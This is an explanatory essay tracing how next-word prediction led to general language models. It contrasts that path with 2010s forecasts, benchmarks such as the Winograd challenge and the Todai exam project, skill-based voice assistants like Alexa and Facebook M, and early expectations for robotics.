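Suppose a model is given "She poured the tea" and the text continues "into a cup". It gives "into" a probability of 1/2, then "a" 1/4, then "cup" 1/8. The loss for each word is the negative natural log of its probability, so the three losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, L, is 1.39. Researchers usually report the perplexity, e^L, which here is 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. If training raises the probability of "cup" to 1/2, the perplexity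 falls to about 2.5. The text doesn't need to be labelled, because the correct prediction is always the next word.

Some words are much harder to predict than others. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", a model has to find the subject of the verb. Continuing "The capital of Peru is" requires knowing a fact, and continuing "She had 17 eggs and broke 9, which left" requires subtraction. None of these skills appears in the formula, but a model that has them predicts better, so training favours them if the network is big enough and the text has enough examples.

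The pressure is weak, though, because words like these make up a small share of any text. A model can reach a respectable perplexity by learning only grammar and common phrases, and learning to subtract would barely lower that perplexity further. Someone watching perplexity fall in 2016 could not easily tell what a much better language model would be able to do.

### Language models from 2013 to 2017

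The most widely used product of this research was the word vector, a list of a few hundred numbers that stands for a word. A network learned the numbers from which words appear near each other, so words with similar uses got similar numbers. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov, then at Google, and others showed that simple arithmetic on these numbers could capture some relationships between words. For example, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". Engineers used word vectors as a component of other language software. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever valued them for letting such software learn from fewer labelled examples.

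Translation systems built from two neural networks followed in 2014. The first network turns the source sentence into numbers. The second, a language model, predicts the translation word by word from those numbers and the words it has already produced.

In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) treated language modelling as a serious subject of its own. They trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and update a running summary of what came before. They tested these on a collection of nearly a billion words that Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) had published with a baseline perplexity of 67.6 (lower is better). The best previous single model had reached 51.3. Jozefowicz and colleagues reached 30.0 with a twentieth of the parameters (the adjustable weights), and 23.7 by combining several models.

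"Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling" (2016) came close to seeing where language modelling could lead. It said that a very good model of language would need large networks and therefore a lot of data. It also noted that language models absorb facts from their training text, and that a model trained on film subtitles could answer simple questions about the colours of objects. But it gave more ordinary reasons for wanting better models, such as improving speech recognition, translation and summarisation. Its dataset would also have made it hard to find out more, because the sentences were in random order and no model trained on them could learn how a story or an argument gets from one sentence to the next.

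Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network for a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict one byte, roughly one character, at a time. They gave it no sentiment labels, but one of its 4,096 units came to track whether a review was positive or negative. Using that unit alone, they classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096. When they held the unit at its positive value, the network wrote favourable reviews, and at its negative value it wrote complaints.

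The likely explanation is that the reviewer's mood helps to predict the next word. The result was direct evidence that prediction alone can teach a network an abstract idea, and Radford and colleagues said that the standard objective was enough "with no modifications". They also reported that the network did slightly worse than a simple word-counting method on reviews of restaurants and other businesses, and that it did badly at comparing descriptions of pictures. To fix these weaknesses, they proposed a bigger network, a better design and a wider mix of text. OpenAI later did all three, but in 2017 the stated aim was still to learn useful representations of text.

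The better design arrived two months later. A recurrent network has to finish one word before it can start the next, which wastes the ability of modern chips to do thousands of calculations at once. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, replaced the running summary with attention, which lets every word draw directly on every other. For each word, their network, the Transformer, computes three lists of numbers. The query represents what kind of information would be relevant to the word, the key represents what kind of information the word can supply, and the value carries the information itself. The network compares a word's query with every key and uses the results as weights in an average of the values:

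Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all the words. QKᵀ multiplies each query by each key, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, stops the products from growing too large. The softmax turns the scaled products into positive weights that add up to 1.

To translate "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large" into French, a program has to translate "it" as either "il", for the trophy, or "elle", for the suitcase. A well-trained Transformer can give "trophy" a high weight when it processes "it", however far apart the two words are.

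Vaswani and colleagues mainly reported results on translation. The Transformer beat the previous best system for English to German by more than two points on BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. For English to French, it set a record for a single model after three and a half days of training on eight chips, using about a fiftieth of the computation behind the best earlier combinations of networks. They also showed that it could analyse the grammar of English sentences, as evidence that the design worked more widely. It was a strong paper about translation, and a reader looking for a route to general AI in June 2017 had little reason to single it out.

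### What looked hard in 2016

In February 2016 Musk told Sutskever he was surprised that the field was taking so long to figure out "concepts". In an email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever replied that solving concepts would not be enough. Researchers would also have to solve unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), transfer learning and lifetime learning. He added, "We're also doing pretty badly with language right now." In July 2017 he was still asking how a system could learn to count, then to multiply, then to solve word problems.

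He was right about the state of language. He listed language, unsupervised learning, transfer and lifetime learning as separate problems, but training on text led to great progress on the first three at the same time. It left lifetime learning, the subject of Sutton's complaint, largely open.

Two public tests had scores in 2016. One was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed as a replacement for the Turing test. In each question, a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if the last word is "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Because only one word changes, tricks such as always choosing the nearest noun get one version right and the other wrong. The challenge's creators assumed that a program would need knowledge about objects,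 sizes and people to do well.

The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in New York in July 2016. Four teams entered six programs, which were given a first round of pronoun puzzles, mostly taken from books. The best program got 58% right, according to the organisers' report, *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*. People scored above 90%. Guessing would have earned 45%, because some questions had more than two possible answers, according to Artificial Detective (2019), a blog by one of the entrants. No program did well enough to be given the true Winograd schemas.

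The later scores are for the original collection of 273 to 285 schemas, on which guessing earns 50%:

| Date | Best result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 57.1% | First system to beat chance |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | Pretrained language model with extra training on pronouns |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | Larger pretrained language model with extra training on similar questions |

*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) gives the first of these figures, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the other two. People score about 95%. The challenge was therefore beaten within three and a half years of the contest, by a method that hardly anyone had used in it. Most of the 2016 programs relied on hand-built knowledge and did no better than chance on new questions.

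Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the contest's organisers, do not think the winning systems had acquired common sense. They cite work showing that scores drop when researchers remove clues in the wording, mark more strictly and account for what was in the model's training data. A system can answer 37 of the 273 questions by simple word association, such as linking roofs with repair and fallen trees with removal. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned in 2011 that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one kind of sentence without making progress on understanding.

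Hofstadter was right about the test. In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues went further and called common sense one of the major unsolved problems in AI, citing the nonsense that language models often produced. Those models were much weaker than today's. The old questions can't show whether current models have common sense, because they have been online since 2011 and a current model has probably been trained on the answers.

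The second test was Japan's hardest university entrance exam. The National Institute of Informatics started the Todai Robot Project in 2011 ("Todai" is short for the University of Tokyo). The project aimed for a high score on the national entrance test by 2016 and a pass in the university's own exam in 2021, according to NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013).

The National Institute of Informatics (2016) reported that the program scored 525 points on a 2016 mock version of the national test, where the average was 454.8. This was 57.1 on the Japanese scale, where 50 is average and each standard deviation counts for 10. The score gave it an 80% chance of admission to at least one faculty at each of 512 private universities, but was too low for the University of Tokyo. The program was strong in mathematics. On a mock of the University of Tokyo's own science-track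 mathematics paper, it translated each problem into formal terms and passed it to algebra software. It fully solved four of the six problems and scored 76.2 on the same scale.

That same month the team gave up on getting its AI into the University of Tokyo. The project's director, Noriko Arai, told reporters that AI was bad at questions requiring "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum", according to The Japan Times (2016). That was a fair description of the obstacle at the time, seven months before the Transformer paper came out.

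In 2019 a pretrained language model called XLNet scored 154 out of 200 on that year's national English paper with little adaptation, and 185 after the team added methods for the question types the model handled poorly, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*. An earlier version of the English solver had used language models, but only to judge whether a sentence sounded natural.

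The Tokyo company LifePrompt gave ChatGPT the actual University of Tokyo entrance exams in 2024, and it failed. In spring 2026, it scored 503 out of 550 on the science exam, against 453 for the best human applicant, and 452 on the humanities exam, against 434, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). Cram-school teachers marked the written answers. A Google model scored 496 in science, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*. Tokyo Weekender reported that ChatGPT got full marks in mathematics but only about 25% on history essay questions. Its weakest area was still extended writing about the world.

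The Todai project's target date was about five years too early for the exam as a whole. Its planners had expected to combine separate programs for grammar, algebra and history, but a single general model that had not been built for the exam achieved the goal.

### The forecasts that came closest

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, came closest to identifying the right source of learning. At the 2016 NIPS machine-learning conference, he compared intelligence to a cake. In the version quoted in Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), unsupervised learning was the bulk of the cake, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. By unsupervised learning he meant predicting any part of the data from the rest, an approach he later renamed self-supervised learning.

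LeCun reasoned that a network with a huge number of weights needs a huge amount of feedback to set them. In his January 2017 slides, *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) estimated that reinforcement learning supplies a few bits once in a while, a human label supplies 10 to 10,000 bits per example, and predicting the next frames of a video supplies millions.

LeCun's cake analogy, in which reinforcement learning was the cherry, was a much better guide to the next decade than the self-play argument Sutskever was making at about the same time. Large-scale prediction came to supply most of what AI systems know, with labels and rewards added afterwards. Reinforcement learning has turned out to matter more than the analogy suggested, given how much of it now goes into reasoning models. LeCun defined common sense as the ability to fill in the blanks, and his list of blanks included missing words. One of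 his examples of common sense was the sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase.

However, LeCun expected progress to come mainly from images and video. The abstract of his 2016 NeurIPS talk, *Predictive Learning*, mentions text last among the kinds of raw data, and most of the slides are about predicting what a camera will see. This is difficult because the same scene can continue in more than one way. A ball on a ridge may roll left or right, and a network trained to minimise its error will predict the average of the two, a blur in the middle. LeCun proposed using generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces a prediction and another is trained to distinguish it from the real thing. He called this approach "the key to predicting under uncertainty".

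Text avoids this problem because the vocabulary is limited. A network can give each word its own probability, such as 40% for "left" and 40% for "right", instead of averaging them. There are too many possible next images to list in this way.

Text looks unpromising by LeCun's measure. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 800,000 takes at most about 20 bits, so a page of 500 words supplies at most 10,000, the same as his most informative labels and far less than video. But the measure doesn't account for what the bits describe. Most of the information in a video is about leaves, shadows and camera noise, while a page contains what a person thought was worth writing down. LeCun partly acknowledged this when he described the millions of bits as "unreliable" on a slide.

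In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni foresaw better than almost anyone else at the time what a general machine would be like to use. They expected it to communicate in ordinary language, because language is the easiest way to tell a machine what to do and because people have written down most of what they know. It would look things up online, help with homework, find bugs and write programs, and people would program computers "simply through communication in natural language". In their longest example, a machine looking after an elderly woman finds her a yoga video, then checks a map and suggests walking to a grocery store for the rest of her exercise. An assistant built on a language model can now do all of this.

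Their training plan was quite different from what worked. The machine would start with no knowledge in a simulated world described in words. A scripted teacher would set it tasks, such as finding an apple, and give a reward of 1 or −1. After this "kindergarten", it would learn from people and the internet. They advised against treating the training data as a fixed collection of examples. They also preferred a network that grows new units as it learns, and doubted whether a fixed network with "immensely large capacity" would develop the right structure.

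GPT-3 can fairly be described as a fixed network of immense capacity trained on a fixed collection of text. The roadmap did not anticipate such a system, which is strange because Mikolov had built some of the best-known language models of the period and helped to create the billion-word test. In the roadmap, the machine reads once it is intelligent, and its teaching depends on rewards that are deliberately rare. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) found that the roadmap lacked concrete suggestions for several parts it called essential.

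Researchers interested in data compression had the right objective before any of them. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a coding program can use −log₂ p bits for a symbol the model gave probability p. In the tea example, "into", "a" and "cup" would take 1, 2 and 3 bits. The network with the sentiment unit needed 1.12 bits per character, while a computer normally uses 8, so it could have shrunk the reviews to about a seventh of their size. In 2006 the AI theorist Marcus Hutter set up a prize for compressing a 100-megabyte extract of Wikipedia, on the grounds that compressing human knowledge well requires understanding it.

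That argument is essentially the modern case for pretraining, made more than a decade earlier. The contest was a poor way to pursue it because the size of the decompression program counts towards the result, which favoured small, ingenious programs. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes, thousands of times as much as the file. Radford and colleagues passed over the Wikipedia extract because it was so small that the main challenge was to stop a network from memorising it. The compression argument did not explain how a good predictor would become a useful assistant.

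### From one model per task to one for many

OpenAI took that step between 2018 and 2020, with three models of nearly the same design. GPT-1, released in June 2018, was a Transformer with 117 million weights, trained to predict the text of about 7,000 unpublished books. After a short second round of training on labelled examples, it classified product reviews well, although Radford and colleagues had written a year earlier that it was unrealistic to expect a model trained on books to capture the exact sentiment of a product review. Each task still needed a separately trained copy of GPT-1, but each copy started with a general knowledge of English.

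GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on about eight million web pages. OpenAI tested it without further training on specific tasks. When a user added "TL;DR:" after an article, the model wrote a summary, because that abbreviation usually comes before one on the web. Its summaries and translations were poor, but it was surprising that it produced them at all, since nobody had trained it to.

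GPT-3, in May 2020, was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion weights, and could pick up a task from a few examples in its input without any change to those weights. Given "dog: chien, house: maison, bread:", it continues with "pain". The web is full of lists, tables and worked exercises, and a model that recognises the pattern in one predicts the rest better. Karpathy told Patel that pretraining gives a network both knowledge and general procedures for completing patterns. He thinks the procedures matter more, and that the knowledge may even hold models back.

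Most of the difference between the three came from scale. Jozefowicz and colleagues used about 0.8 billion words of training text, while Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The answer to Sutskever's question about counting, multiplying and word problems was to train one network on text that contains all three, which almost nobody proposed in 2017.

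As of late 2026, models first trained to predict text can hold conversations, translate, write and repair large programs, prove new theorems, interpret images and carry out long tasks on a computer. Their training also includes reinforcement learning, but no system trained without text prediction can do nearly as wide a range of tasks.

### Main road or detour

LeCun does not see this as a vindication. Fortune (2025) reported that he left Meta after 12 years to found a company, AMI Labs, just as Meta was putting more of its effort into language models. Brown University (2026) reported that in April 2026 he said the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that these models would reach human-level intelligence, and called that assumption "complete BS". AMI Labs had by then announced more than $1 billion of funding, so LeCun has a financial interest in being right,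 as do the companies he criticises.

His alternative is the world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change if the agent takes a particular action. An agent with a good world model can try out several plans internally and carry out the best one. It has to learn from video, audio and other sensor data, because writing leaves out most of what happens when someone pours water or backs a car into a space. This is almost exactly the design in his 2017 slides, where the agent simulates the world before it acts. He wants such systems to have lasting memory as well, and to be "controllable and safe by design", in the transcript published in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

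LeCun grants that language models can pass the bar exam and write code. But at a conference in 2026 he called them "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video or readings from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. He thinks this is why there are still no household robots or cars that can drive themselves anywhere, and he cites their absence as evidence against the models.

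Karpathy's verdict on Universe was that the language model had to come first. This works as a reply to LeCun, although Karpathy wasn't answering him. LeCun could object that Universe's agents had no world model either. Karpathy also points out that the Transformer learns from audio and video as readily as from text. If so, "language model" is becoming a poor name for these systems, and they could take in LeCun's sensor data without a change of approach. The ChatGPT model that passed the Tokyo exam read the questions as images, according to Inquirer, though a printed page is very different from a moving camera's video. In October 2025 Karpathy agreed with part of the criticism, saying that agents still could not learn continually and were not good enough with images and sound. He expected fixing this to take about a decade.

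In slides from 2017, LeCun argued that people can resolve the trophy sentence because they know how the world works, and that machines would have to learn this by observing it. Text predictors learned to resolve such sentences without observing the world. Either they extracted some knowledge of sizes and containers from writing, or the sentence never tested for that knowledge, as Hofstadter suspected. LeCun can take the second view, but then he needs a better test, and the usual candidates are physical tasks.

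Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what general AI has to include. Language models have so far been the main route to AI that can do intellectual desk work, and each new model makes it harder to defend the claim that they are a dead end. Whether they can also lead to AI that does manual work is still an open question. LeCun's position implies that robots controlled by descendants of language models will stay unreliable however much text and computing power goes into them, and that systems trained to predict video will overtake them. If such robots learn to do ordinary housework, he will have been right in 2016 that most learning would be unsupervised, but wrong that video would matter more than text.

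## Voice assistants and chatbots

People could talk to their phones years before most of them had heard of language models. Apple launched Siri in 2011, and by the end of 2015 Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook each had an assistant too. These products began with simple tasks such as setting timers. The companies expected them to become more general as developers added abilities and the software learned from its users.

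### What the companies expected

Amazon introduced Alexa, the assistant in its Echo speaker, on 6 November 2014. *Amazon debuts Siri-style virtual speaker* (2014) quotes the company's promise that Echo "continually learns and adds more functionality over time". Seven months later, Amazon (2015) listed some of the additions, including two audio services, smart lights, sports scores and traffic reports. Outside developers then began to add abilities, which Amazon calls skills. When the total passed 15,000 in 2017, EE World's *Amazon's Alexa is a fast learner* took the number as a sign of how quickly the assistant was learning, although people had written all of the skills.

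Microsoft had a more ambitious plan. "Bots are the new apps," its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told developers on 30 March 2016, according to *Microsoft pitches intelligent conversations* (2016). In the accompanying demonstration, Microsoft's assistant Cortana added a Dublin conference to an employee's calendar, then contacted a hotel chain's bot, which suggested a room and helped to book it. Four months later, Microsoft's *Progress in the shift to conversational computing* (2016) compared assistants to "meta apps or browsers", through which people would reach everything else. Nadella also expected Cortana to learn about the user, their organisation and the world, according to *Bots to the future* (2016) by IMDA, a Singapore government agency.

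### Intents, slots and skills

*Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes the system Amazon built for adding skills to Alexa. One of its examples is a horoscope skill. A user might open it and ask, "What will the horoscope for Leo be on Friday?"

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
2. A classifier chooses an intent, the kind of action the user wants, from a list that the skill's developer wrote. Here it chooses "GetHoroscope".
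3. The software fills in the slots, which are the details that the intent needs. The sign is Leo and the date is Friday.
4. Alexa sends the intent and slots to the developer's own program, which looks up the horoscope and returns it as text for Alexa to read aloud.

The developer supplies a few sample sentences with blanks, such as "what is the horoscope for {Sign}". The system is guaranteed to recognise those sentences, and a statistical model trained on them handles small variations. If the user leaves a blank unfilled, the software can ask for the missing detail, as when someone orders a taxi without giving a destination.

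Suppose a user asks a voice assistant's horoscope skill, "Will Friday be better for Leo or Virgo?" Anyone who can read both horoscopes could answer. The skill only fetches text, and it has one slot for a sign and no intent for comparing two, so at best it will read out one of the horoscopes.

A request such as "If Leo's horoscope for Friday is bad, move my dentist appointment" is even harder because it also requires the calendar. Kumar and colleagues explain that a user inside a skill could not reach any of Alexa's built-in abilities until the skill exited. Amazon sensibly wanted to stop badly made skills from spoiling the rest of the product, but the restriction also prevented a single request from combining a skill with a built-in ability. Much simpler requests could also fail. Scientific American described an assistant that could not handle percentages because it had no way to convert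 them to its software's internal scale.

By November 2017 Alexa had more than 25,000 skills, and developers were adding hundreds a week. That many skills make about 312 million pairs, and even more combinations of three or more. Under this design, somebody would have to write code for each combination that users wanted.

Mikolov and colleagues had proposed a better test of progress in their 2015 roadmap: a machine that has mastered addition should find subtraction easy to learn. Alexa's skills mostly fail this test. Amazon did offer developers ready-made slots for things like dates, and it used recorded requests to improve speech recognition for everyone. The promise that Echo would keep learning was partly true, because the system got better at recognising speech. But learning to handle requests about horoscopes did not help it handle requests about dentists.

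### The people behind Facebook M

Facebook tried to get around these limits by having people help the software. In August 2015 it began testing M, an assistant in its Messenger app that could buy gifts, book restaurants and argue with a cable company. Messenger's head, David Marcus, said M was "powered by artificial intelligence that's trained and supervised by people" (quoted in The Star, *Facebook testing personal digital assistant inside Messenger*, 2015).

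BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* explains that the software drafted a reply, and a contractor either sent it or wrote a better one. Both choices gave the system information about what a good reply looked like. Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs* reports that the contractors also recorded the steps they took to fulfil a request. Facebook hoped that M would eventually need much less help. "I think we have a good chance" of scaling it up, Marcus said in November 2015, "otherwise we wouldn't be doing it."

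Facebook's M never had more than about 2,000 testers, according to The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018). Leek (2016), in *Should I make a chatbot or a better FAQ?*, noted that Facebook first estimated it would need tens of thousands of examples to replace a person, then raised this to millions or more. Even one million examples would have required 500 requests from each tester, with contractors on duty day and night to handle them.

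The version of M that Facebook released to all its American users in April 2017 could do six things, such as suggest stickers, start a poll or hail a ride, according to Opus Research's *The New M* (2017). It was not very good at judging when to make a suggestion. CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) reported that M suggested making dinner plans while a reporter and her friend were discussing a novel that featured bloodless corpses. Facebook closed the original service on 19 January 2018.

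Facebook's assistant M looks less foolish now than it did then. OpenAI later trained InstructGPT and ChatGPT on people's answers and judgements too, but it started with a pretrained network, so a modest number of examples was enough. M's contractors were trying to teach the software nearly everything by handling individual requests, such as restaurant bookings.

### Messaging bots

Facebook opened Messenger to other companies' bots in April 2016. Customers were meant to type what they wanted, and the bot would do the work of a shop assistant or a call centre. Within a year Facebook had scaled back the plan because bots failed at a high rate. The Register's *Confirmed* (2017) describes the new design, which gave bots a permanent menu of buttons and let developers turn off typing altogether. Syd Lawrence, who ran a bot-making company, said that "no one wants to talk to a chatbot" and welcomed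 the change.

Lawrence was right about the bots of 2017. A menu works better than an empty text box because it shows users the bot's list of intents, so they don't waste time asking for anything else. But a bot that needs a menu largely contradicts Nadella's idea that conversation would replace apps.

### The Alexa Prize

Amazon knew that Alexa could not hold a conversation, and in September 2016 it announced the Alexa Prize, a contest in which university teams built bots to chat with Alexa's users about popular topics such as sports, politics and films. Judges had to give a bot an average score of at least 4 out of 5 and find at least two-thirds of their conversations with it coherent and engaging for 20 minutes, according to Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge 2022*. A team that met this target would win a $1 million research grant for its university.

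Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, who ran the first contest, expected this to take several years (*Conversational AI*, 2018). By the end of the 2017 semi-finals, the 15 bots had an average rating of 2.87 from ordinary users, and half of the conversations ended within 1 minute 35 seconds. More than a fifth of replies were wrong, irrelevant or inappropriate.

The contest rewarded good scriptwriting, although it was meant to advance research. Most teams took some replies from hand-written rules and templates, techniques that go back to ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot. Neural networks that wrote their own replies played a smaller part. Ram and colleagues found that improving the user's experience of the conversation took the least effort and brought the biggest gains, and that teams that concentrated on the science at its expense did not come out on top.

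Judges in the finals talked to the bots for longer than the public did. The University of Washington's bot, which won in 2017, scored 3.17 and its conversations with the judges averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds, Amazon reported. The 2018 winner did slightly worse, with a score of 3.1 and an average of 9 minutes 59 seconds, according to Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize winner is the University of California, Davis* (2018).

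By 2021 conversations were longer. All three finalists had at least one conversation that reached 20 minutes, which had happened only once in the three earlier contests, according to VentureBeat's *Amazon taps its socialbot challenge to boost conversational AI*. The winner, Alquist from Czech Technical University, averaged 14 minutes 14 seconds and scored 3.28. Alquist followed a prepared scenario on each topic and used a language model for the rest. In Amazon's *Advancing the field of conversational AI with the Alexa Prize*, team leader Jakub Konrád recalled that Alquist and some users had talked about their partners, though "we never actually programmed anything like that".

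The hand-written material became unnecessary only in 2023. Johnston, Flagg and colleagues (2023) reported in *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* that, for the first time, bots that relied on prompting a large language model for every topic could compete with the rest. The winner, *GauchoChat* (2023), used language models to write most of its replies. Yet users gave lower ratings overall than in 2021, and no team reached the target. Johnston and colleagues blamed slow replies, which matter more in speech than in text, and higher expectations now that the public had tried ChatGPT.

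### Learning to predict the reply

The method that eventually produced general chatbots was public before Facebook launched M. In June 2015, Google researchers Vinyals and Le published *A Neural Conversational Model*, which described a network trained to predict the next line of a conversation from the lines before it. They wrote almost no rules and defined no intents or slots. One version learned from an IT helpdesk's chat logs and could sometimes lead a user through a problem with a remote connection. Another learned from 62 million sentences of film subtitles.

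The version trained on subtitles correctly answered that cats have tails and can't fly, and that two plus two is four. It also answered that spiders have three legs and that ten minus two is seventy-two. When asked about its job in two different ways, it answered first that it was a lawyer and then that it was a doctor. Vinyals and Le were encouraged that it could answer new questions at all, but they did not think the method would solve conversation. They argued that people talk to achieve something over many turns, and that predicting the next line does not capture this. The model also had no general knowledge of the world and nothing to keep its answers consistent.

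A year later OpenAI still saw no promising algorithm for carrying on a conversation, even though Sutskever had developed the underlying method with Vinyals and Le in 2014. The people best placed to recognise that method's potential had seen its early results and, reasonably, expected to need something else.

Larger models and more training data supplied much of what earlier chatbots lacked. In 2020 Facebook released a chatbot with up to 9 billion adjustable weights, which used the Transformer design and 1.5 billion examples of dialogue from Reddit, according to Fortune's *Facebook creates the most human chatbot yet* (2020). OpenAI started with a broader range of text, most of it not conversation, and released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Vinyals and Le's objection was partly right, since prediction alone did not produce a good assistant. But developers could improve the predictor by training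 it further on human examples and preferences, without having to replace it.

### Rebuilding the assistants

Companies with older assistants then had to rebuild or replace them using language models. Microsoft dropped the Cortana app from Windows in 2023 and promoted Copilot, which used OpenAI's models. In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa rebuilt on language models, including Amazon's own and Anthropic's Claude. Google began replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on phones in 2025 and later extended the changeover into 2026.

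Apple had the most trouble updating its assistant. In June 2024 it promised a Siri that could draw on a user's messages and calendar and act inside apps, but it postponed that version in March 2025. In January 2026, about 15 years after Siri came to the iPhone, Apple and its competitor Google announced that Apple's next generation of models, which would also power Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini.

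Conversational AI did reach mass use, as Nadella predicted. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and Google reported that month that its Gemini app had 650 million monthly users. By late 2026, more than a billion people were using AI. None of the 2016 forecasts quoted here gave a year for this, so they can't be called late, but mass use took at least six years to arrive.

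Contrary to expectations, generality did not come from thousands of separate skills, and users did not teach assistants about the world. Most of the companies expected to lead also failed to do so. A laboratory that sold no phones or speakers took the lead, and of the five companies that had assistants in 2015, only Google now has a leading general chatbot that runs on its own leading model.

### Did the assistants help?

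One defence of the old assistants is that they helped later AI systems develop. In 2016 Jaime Carbonell, a language technology specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought bots might be most useful for gathering data to train larger AI systems, according to Scientific American's *Facebook Messenger Looks to Shed Bot Baggage*.

There is some evidence that recordings from voice assistants helped improve speech recognition. During the first Alexa Prize, Amazon added hundreds of thousands of transcribed remarks to its training data, along with text from other sources, and errors on conversational speech fell by nearly a third. But ChatGPT became popular as a text chatbot, and OpenAI trained its speech recognition system, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, so an assistant's recordings were evidently not essential.

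The conversations themselves contributed less. Users spent over 40,000 hours talking to the 2017 bots, which at 150 words a minute is about 360 million words. Llama 3 was trained on roughly 40,000 times as much text. Amazon collected far more speech through ordinary use of Alexa, but repeated commands such as turning off the lights are of little use for training a model. The contest conversations were of some use for adapting existing models, and from 2019 Amazon gave the teams a version of GPT-2 further trained on earlier contestants' conversations.

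Siri and Alexa may have gotten people used to talking to computers, but they also taught people to speak in short commands and expect little. In 2023, Johnston and colleagues observed influence in the other direction, with chatbots changing what people wanted from Alexa.

The structured request may be the most useful idea that today's assistants inherited from earlier ones. Kumar and colleagues compared an intent to a function in a program, and its slots to the values the function needs. When a language model today checks a calendar or books a room, it usually writes a request in much the same form, with the name of a tool and the details to pass to it. Unlike the earlier systems, the model can also use a tool it wasn't trained on by reading a description of it, then choose its next step based on the result. For example, it can fetch Leo's horoscope and move a dentist appointment if the news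 is bad, without anyone having written code for that combination.

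## Robots and self-driving cars

In the mid-2010s many engineers and executives expected cars to drive themselves within a few years and robots to start doing housework soon afterwards. Some researchers also believed that a machine would need a body to become generally intelligent, or that controlling a body would at least be good practice for it. These beliefs don't depend on each other, because a robot could be very good at folding towels without bringing general AI closer, and a general AI could run in a data centre without a body.

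### Why robots looked close

Gill Pratt made one of the best-known cases for optimism in *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* (2015). He had run the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest organised by the US military's research agency. He compared robotics to the period about half a billion years ago when animals diversified very quickly. One theory is that this happened because animals evolved vision, which made it much easier to hunt and find mates.

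Deep learning was now giving machines something like vision, while computing, data storage and communications improved exponentially. Pratt also counted on "cloud robotics", in which robots share data and computing power over a network. If 1,000 robots practise for an hour each, every robot can benefit from all 1,000 hours. Pratt thought this could start a "virtuous cycle of explosive growth".

His own contest gave reason for doubt. At the finals in June 2015, 23 teams attempted eight tasks, such as driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. People supervised the robots from a distance over a deliberately unreliable connection. Only three teams completed all eight tasks, according to Robotiq's *From face plants to foundation models*, and videos of the robots falling became popular online. Better vision alone doesn't prevent such falls, because a robot can recognise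 a door handle and still lose its balance when it pulls.

A panel convened by Stanford University made a more careful forecast in its 2016 report *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. It expected self-driving transport to become commonplace soon, but thought technical limits and the cost of reliable mechanical parts would restrict robots to narrow commercial uses for the foreseeable future. The panel was too optimistic about cars but has so far been right about robots.

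### Why a body might matter

The best argument that intelligence needs a body comes from evolution, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks made it around 1990. Animals that could see, move and stay alive in a changing world took billions of years to evolve. Language and abstract reasoning appeared only in the last small fraction of that time. If time is a rough measure of difficulty, seeing and moving are most of the problem, and reasoning is a fairly small addition to a creature that can already do them.

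Another argument is that a machine without a body can talk about the world but can't understand it. A child learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, while a program trained only on text learns how the word relates to other words.

A weaker claim, that having a body is good training for an AI, is easier to defend. A robot has to see, plan and act at the same time, and it gets immediate feedback on whether it was right. The physical world is also far more varied than any game. OpenAI's founders had similar reasons for making a household robot one of their goals. But real robots are slow, expensive and easy to break, so they are poorly suited to collecting the millions of attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

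### Learning in simulation

The usual solution is to train in simulation. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, faster than real time, and nothing breaks when they fail. But no simulation is exact, so a network may learn to rely on the simulator's particular friction or timing and then fail when a real object is slightly more slippery.

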